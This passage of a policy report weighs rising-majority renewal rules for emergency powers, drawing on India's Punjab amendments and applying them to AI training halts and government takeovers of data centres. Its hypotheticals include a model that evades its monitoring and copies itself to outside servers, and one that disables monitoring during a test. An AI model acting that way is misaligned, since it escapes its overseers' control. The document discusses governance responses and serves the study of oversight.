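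By day 130 the government needs 22 votes from outside, which either B or C could supply.

The emergency lapses on day 190. A week later the government declares another, citing new intelligence about the same group. The Court finds no new event, so the declaration needs 134 votes before it can take effect again, and the government does not have them. If there had been more bombings, 101 votes within ten days would have been enough. The weak point is the Court, which must be willing to rule against a frightened government within three days. Even if it does, a false claim still gives the government emergency powers for those three days.

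### What each alternative prevents

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Flat supermajority | A bare majority imposes or renews an emergency alone | A minority blocks the first response |
| Absolute time limit | Any majority, however large, renews forever | The danger outlasts the limit |
| Conditions that tighten | Renewal continues after its stated reason has gone | The government changes the conditions |
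| Powers that narrow | The harshest measures continue out of habit | A milder emergency never ends |
| Minority right to force a debate, inquiry or vote | The majority avoids explaining itself | The majority wins the vote anyway |
| Rising majority | The governing majority keeps renewing alone | A dominant party meets every threshold |

A flat supermajority suits countries where the initial declaration is itself open to distrust. International IDEA lists Croatia, Guatemala, Mauritius and Nigeria among the countries that require a supermajority to approve a declaration. It suggests that strong political checks of this kind may prevent abuse better than a narrow list of permitted grounds, but warns that a high threshold can delay or obstruct a necessary declaration. An absolute limit, like Poland's, is the only rule in the table whose own terms would have stopped El Salvador's 57 extensions,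 and only if the government could neither amend the limit nor declare a new emergency.

A less familiar alternative is to narrow emergency powers over time. A law might allow detention without charge for the first 60 days, curfews for the first 120, and border controls for as long as the emergency lasts. This partly answers Cole's objection to the minority veto, because useful powers can continue after others expire. It also binds a party that holds every seat in the chamber, unless that party changes the law. However, Alivizatos and colleagues say that measures may become stricter if the situation worsens, which a schedule that only narrows would forbid. The law could let the legislature restore an expired measure by a higher majority, which would combine narrowing powers with a supermajority requirement.

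### India's conditions and the Punjab amendments

India has tried conditions that tighten with time. Article 356 of its constitution lets the central government impose "president's rule", taking over a state whose government can no longer function constitutionally. Parliament must approve president's rule within two months and then every six months, by ordinary majorities, for at most three years.

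The 44th Amendment of 1978 rewrote clause 5 of the article to forbid extending president's rule past the first year unless two conditions hold. A national emergency must be in force in India or at least part of the state, and the Election Commission must certify that president's rule has to continue because of difficulties in holding state elections. The second condition is more interesting because the government must convince an independent body, however many seats it holds in parliament.

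The government got around this in Punjab, where a separatist insurgency was under way, by amending the constitution. In 1984 the 48th Amendment let the president's rule that had begun there in October 1983 run for two years without meeting the conditions. Another period began in May 1987, and the 59th Amendment of 1988 exempted it from the conditions so that it could reach the three-year maximum. Parliament repealed this exemption in early 1990, but that April the 64th Amendment raised the maximum for Punjab to three and a half years. The 67th raised it to four years in October, and the 68th to five in March 1991. President's rule ended in February 1992, after four years and nine months.

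Each amendment needed the support of two-thirds of the members voting in each house and a majority of that house's total membership. In 1988 the Congress party held about three-quarters of the lower house. After the 1989 election no party held 40 per cent, so the last three amendments needed votes from rival parties. The time limit had in effect become a rule that renewal required a two-thirds vote, and Parliament reached that threshold three times in a year.

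This is some evidence that broad agreement can sustain a long emergency, as Ackerman intended. But Punjab elected only 13 of the roughly 540 members of the lower house, so nearly everyone voting represented people who did not live under president's rule. A national supermajority may protect a single region poorly, so a drafter could also require the consent of that region's members. A ban on amending Article 356 while president's rule was in force anywhere would have blocked all of these extensions. The government would then have had to hold an election during an insurgency or find another legal route.

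### Letting a minority force the question

Vermeule calls rules that let a voting minority make a decision, instead of only blocking one, "submajority rules". For example, one-fifth of the members present in either house of the US Congress can force a recorded vote. Under the "Seven Member Rule", a minority of certain committees can require the executive to disclose information. Vermeule argues that such rules can benefit the whole institution by making a majority account for itself in public.

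India's 44th Amendment lets one-tenth of the lower house demand a special sitting within 14 days to consider a resolution against a national emergency. In a 200-seat chamber, that would take 20 members. The six-monthly reviews in the US National Emergencies Act had no such provision.

Vermeule proposes using submajority rules for decisions that are hard to undo, such as releasing information, because the majority can reverse other decisions the minority forces. This suits emergencies well. If a fifth of the members force the government to publish the number of detainees, no later vote can make that number secret again. Forcing a vote on ending the emergency is a weaker power, since a majority loyal to the government will win, but it puts every member's position on record. The minority also takes a much smaller risk than it would with a veto, because its members can demand answers without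 being blamed for the next attack.

### When a rising majority is worth adding

A minority's right to force debates and disclosures carries little risk and is probably worth having in any system. A rising majority requirement carries more risk, so it needs a more specific justification. It makes most sense for a danger that is likely to fade but has no predictable end. If the drafters know roughly how long the powers will be useful, a fixed limit is simpler.

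For the rule to work, the government must also have enough seats to win the early votes alone but too few to win the later ones. If it can win them all, a time limit or an outside certifier will restrain it more. If it cannot win even the first alone, the rule works like a flat supermajority from the start. Opposition members must be free to vote no, and they need enough information to judge whether the danger has passed. This is one reason to combine the rule with a right to force disclosure.

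Finally, the government must not be able to get the same powers from another statute, or change the rule with fewer votes than it needs to renew the emergency. If all these conditions are met, a rising majority is the only option that lets the government respond at once with its own votes, lets the emergency continue for as long as the danger does, and lets the opposition end it without having to prove anything to a court.

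## Would a rising majority suit emergency powers over AI?

A rising majority would probably suit powers that let a government take control of AI systems. It is much less suited to temporary halts on AI development, because the danger that justifies a halt may grow from month to month. Both are AI emergency powers, which are temporary government powers to halt, restrict, inspect or take over AI systems, training or computing facilities in a crisis. Applying Ackerman's thresholds to AI is this report's own extension.

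### Who could stop an AI system, and when?

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, offered Congress a model bill on advanced AI. *Model Legislation* (2024) combined emergency powers with permits for developers, monitoring of hardware and a new government office. A critic complained that the emergency powers would last six months. Green-Lowe replied for the group in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Ackerman's proposal uses the same interval but requires approval from the legislature, so the bill's limit restrains officials below the president but not the president.

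In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations to give a government minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during "an AI security or operational emergency". More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, according to *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* by ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on it with Sobel. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

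American proposals define the danger more precisely. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending".

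The AI company Anthropic used a similar threshold in a draft bill it showed to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. After similar complaints from safety advocates, the company said it would revise the draft, Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

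A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but set out five principles for legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, one would let the government block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Parekh points out that the government could act even without an imminent risk, which makes the proposal closer to a permanent licensing system than to an emergency power.

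David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors.

### An emergency with no attack

Ackerman would allow a state of emergency only after an actual attack, but under most of these AI proposals a risk would be enough to justify emergency powers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would let the government intervene when "an imminent threat outruns the standards in force", subject to prompt court review.

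It makes sense to let a risk trigger AI emergency powers, because a government that had to wait for 50 deaths before halting a model might be unable to halt it by then. But a risk is much easier to invent or exaggerate than an attack, so an AI emergency needs better outside checks from the first day. A prompt court hearing would help, and the legislature's first vote would matter more than in Ackerman's scheme.

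That vote might also be harder to win. After a bombing, everyone can see the damage, and the executive can expect a large majority. If a company reports that a model has disabled its monitoring during a test, nobody has died and experts may disagree about what happened. Legislators might at first be too calm rather than too frightened. Ackerman's low first threshold would still be useful, but for a different reason. It would let the government act on evidence that many members did not yet find convincing.

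An AI emergency may also have no clear end. Months without a second attack are some evidence that a terrorist group has failed, but a quiet period after an AI incident might mean only that a halt is working or that the next model is not finished. Voting every two months also cannot prevent harm that a government or an AI system does within hours.

### A government that keeps control

The first fear is that a government will use an AI crisis to take lasting control of powerful systems. Recent events make this fear more plausible. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully and called its actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts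 to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

Techdirt traces the dispute to defence secretary Pete Hegseth's demands about what Anthropic's models should be able to do, in an account openly hostile to him. The judge found that the government had retaliated against the company in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and had denied it due process.

This case supports strict limits on state power over AI companies. It offers weaker support for a rising majority, because the government used procurement and security powers that would not have been subject to a renewal vote. A judge stopped the government without any need for a legislative vote.

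A rising majority would be a stronger check on a formal takeover. Suppose a government seizes a company's data centre and wants to keep it for a year. Under Ackerman's thresholds, a coalition with 230 of 400 seats would need opposition votes to renew the emergency after about two months. The opposition could demand to know what officials were doing with the machines, and refuse if the answer was unsatisfactory.

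But a failed renewal vote would end only the legal authority, and the government might keep some of the benefits of the takeover. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Officials could copy the weights during the emergency, return the building when it lapsed, and keep using the model. The statute would therefore have to require them to delete every copy when the emergency lapsed, and give someone outside the executive enough access to verify the deletion.

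The government's own use of AI also needs a rule. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If drafters borrowed that definition for an emergency law, a halt could stop private training while officials kept training models in a seized facility. That would be the most dangerous combination, because the state would grow stronger relative to its rivals.

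Ackerman's schedule assumes that a government will find the sixth month's vote no easier to win than the first. A government with sole control of a very capable model might find it easier, for instance by using the model for surveillance or to find material to threaten opponents with. The threshold for takeovers should probably start high, as Kenya's does, instead of reaching its highest level after six months. A high first threshold is less risky here if the government can still order the system shut down after a takeover lapses.

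### A safeguard that lapses while the danger grows

The second fear is that a minority will end a necessary halt just as the danger worsens. Ackerman expects both the confusion and the case for emergency powers to diminish within months. By contrast, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

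Under the earlier calculation about mistaken votes, a legislator should vote to renew when the chance that the halt is still needed exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the harm of a needless renewal and *b* the harm of a mistaken lapse. Suppose the two harms are equal at the first vote, and *b* then doubles every two months while *a* stays the same.

| Vote | *b* compared with *a* | Renew if the chance that the halt is still needed is above | Ackerman's threshold |
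|---|---|---|---|
| First | Equal | 50% | More than 50% |
| Second | 2 times | 33% | 60% |
| Third | 4 times | 20% | 70% |
| Fourth | 8 times | 11% | 80% |

By the fourth vote, each legislator should be willing to renew on much weaker evidence, but the rule requires many more of them to agree. The last two columns are not directly comparable, but they move in opposite directions, whereas both would rise for terrorism as Ackerman describes it.

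The doubling is an arbitrary assumption, and the harm from a halt could grow as well. Patients would wait longer for new medicines, and developers in other countries might catch up. If *a* doubled as fast as *b*, the figure in the third column would stay at 50 per cent, which would still support a steady threshold rather than a rising one.

A halt might also keep the danger from growing, though probably not completely. Nobody covered by it could train a larger model, but researchers would continue to find better methods and companies could go on buying chips. When the halt lapsed, companies might start larger training runs than they could have before it, all within a few days of each other. In this respect, a halt that ends suddenly because a renewal vote falls ten votes short seems worse than one that is replaced by permanent rules.

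A rising majority would also make an international halt harder to arrange. Anthropic has suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on arms control, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company said the leading labs would have to take part, with credible proof of what they had done. A foreign government would have less reason to stop its own labs if 81 members of a 400-seat parliament could let training restart by blocking the next renewal.

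### How many votes would a company need?

In that chamber, the blocking minority falls from 200 members at the first vote to 81 at the fourth. A company that wanted to end a halt at the first vote would have to win over the whole opposition and 30 members of the governing coalition. By the fourth vote, one party with 90 seats would be enough, even if nine of its members ignored the leadership.

AI companies could afford to lobby against renewal. The FRONTIER Act defines "very large" developers as those that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A two-month halt might cost such a company more than any regional road project would cost the government. The company could promise to invest in the districts of members whose votes it needed, and they could defend those votes by pointing to jobs. Terrorists have no comparable way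 to lobby for the end of an emergency.

Public opinion might counteract this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported the view that voters in the 2026 midterm elections had signalled that they were "unhappy about AI". A member who voted on behalf of a large company to restart training might lose votes at the next election, particularly if another incident followed. But that pressure would be weakest where the company had built its data centres and hired the most people.

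Sacks's charge of regulatory capture suggests a different danger, that the leading company might want a halt to continue because it would stop rivals from catching up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the race when he called for a slower pace. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

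A rising majority would give some protection against this kind of capture. By the fourth vote, the leading company would need 320 members on its side to prolong the halt, while its rivals would need only 81 to end it. The rule helps whichever companies want to resume training, whether or not their reasons are good. This should reassure people who think the industry mainly wants to protect its leaders, but not those who think it mainly wants fewer restrictions.

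### Who would tell legislators the facts?

Few legislators could judge for themselves whether a model was still dangerous. They would depend on the executive and the companies, both of which would have something to gain from the vote.

The executive has not been forthcoming so far. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that in August 2026 the US government was setting up a process for reviewing advanced models, and that the details of the process remained largely confidential. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information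 on AI Testing Framework*.

Ackerman argues that the opposition can counter secrecy by refusing to renew the emergency until it sees the documents. This threat is riskier when the emergency power is a halt on training. If the government still withholds the documents and the opposition votes no, the companies can start training again, whatever the documents contained. The threat works better against a government takeover, because the government would then lose something it wanted.

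Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing facts, but it matters how independent they are and who sees their reports first. Under Anthropic's draft bill, labs could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny. The FRONTIER Act would require the organisations that verify developers' safety measures to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Under either proposal, the executive would probably still know more than the opposition on the day of a renewal vote.

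A drafter could require evaluators to send each report to Ackerman's opposition-led committee and to the government at the same time. Amodei proposes evaluators who work inside the labs with employee-like access. They would be well placed to tell the committee, before each vote, what had changed since the last one. The committee would also need a few technical staff of its own to interpret the test results.

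### A training halt, then a seized data centre

Suppose again that the government holds 230 of the chamber's 400 seats and opposition parties A, B and C hold 20, 60 and 90. On 1 March a company reports that a model in training has evaded its monitoring and copied itself to outside servers. The government halts every training run above 10²⁶ operations. All parties support the halt on 8 March. On 8 May it needs 240 votes and wins 310, from the government, A and B.

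On 10 June officials discover that one company has continued training in secret, and they take over its data centre. A approves of the takeover. B wants to keep the halt but thinks the government should have shut the data centre down instead of running it, and C opposes both measures.

Under Ackerman's single vote on the whole package, the takeover would not need a vote until 8 July, four weeks later, whereas a new emergency would have needed one within a week. The government could therefore add its harshest measure during a term that the legislature had approved for milder ones.

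By 8 July the threshold is 280 votes. The government and A have 250, so B decides the result, but it must either end the halt it supports or continue the takeover it opposes. Separate votes would solve that problem but raise the question of whether the takeover has its own schedule of rising thresholds or shares the one that started in March.

| How the law treats the two measures | Halt ends | Takeover ends |
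|---|---|---|
| One vote, and B votes no | 8 July | 8 July |
| One vote, and B votes yes | 8 September | 8 September |
| Separate votes, separate clocks | 8 September | 17 October |
| Separate votes, one clock | 8 September | 8 July |

If the takeover had its own clock, it would start again at the lowest threshold. The government would win the 17 June vote on its own and the 17 August vote with A's help. It would not lose until 17 October, after more than four months in the data centre. The shared clock works better because a takeover responding to the same incident would face the threshold already in force.

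None of these versions keeps the halt in force. On 8 September it needs 320 votes and has 310. Unless C provides the missing votes in exchange for concessions from the government, the halt ends even though more than three-quarters of the chamber's members want to continue it.

The step-down rule in Ackerman's footnote would then make matters worse. Until 8 November, the government would need 320 votes for a new halt. If a company finished a much more capable model in October, the danger might be greater than it had been in March, but C could still block the response. An exception for new events might not help, because a court could reasonably decide that a better model was not an event until it caused an incident.

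### Separate rules for control and for safety

The two fears call for different voting rules, so the powers could be split. Renewing measures that give the state control of an AI system would require a rising majority, while lasting safety rules would pass as ordinary law. Running someone else's data centre makes the government more powerful, but limiting how companies train AI does not, as long as the limit also applies to the government's own projects.

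The next table shows one version for a 400-seat chamber in a country whose constitution takes two-thirds of all members to amend.

| Power | Term | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Until repeal | Ordinary law |
| Limits on training dangerous models, for every developer | Until repeal | Ordinary law |
| General halt on large training runs | Two months | 201 each time |
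| Shutdown of one company's data centre | One month | 201, then 240 |
| State takeover of a data centre | One month | 240 within a week, then 267 |

An order to shut down a single company falls between a general halt and a takeover. It gives the government no new capability, but the government could use it to punish a critic, as the case against Anthropic suggests. A court should therefore review each order within days, whatever the legislature decides.

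In the example, the takeover would win 250 votes on 17 June and fail on 17 July, when it would need 267. The government's own votes would be enough to continue the halt after 8 September. A company that wanted to end the halt would have to win over at least 30 members of the governing coalition, instead of one opposition party.

The drawback is that a loyal majority could renew the halt for years without any opposition votes. This is easier to accept if the halt covers every developer, because the government's friends in the industry would then want it to end too. Accepting it also means judging that keeping the halt by mistake does less harm than letting it lapse by mistake. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases within a few years, or fears that an authoritarian state will take the lead, could reasonably disagree.

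The halt would work best as a temporary measure while the legislature prepares permanent limits. Parekh reports that Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do over caps on computing power, with a qualified agency in charge. An agency could block a model that had a dangerous capability but lacked matching safeguards, and let other training continue. If the legislature passed such limits during the halt, a lapse would matter much less. This approach departs from Ackerman's plan to cut back ordinary powers.

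Congress might not act in time. Stanton reported in November that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled, though Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January. The president could still veto a bill. State laws could fill part of the gap if Congress left them in force. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and to leave companies liable for the harm they cause, a position Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

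Officials could also try to avoid the higher threshold by describing a takeover as an inspection, particularly if the law already gave evaluators the same access as an employee. The law should therefore define a takeover by what officials can do with the model. A measure should count as one if it lets them run the model for their own purposes, change it or keep a copy of its weights, but not if it only lets them read test results and watch a training run.

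Permanent rules can become too weak as well as too strong. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation, but not lower it. As methods improve, developers may be able to train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations than that, and the rules would not cover it unless Congress changed the law.
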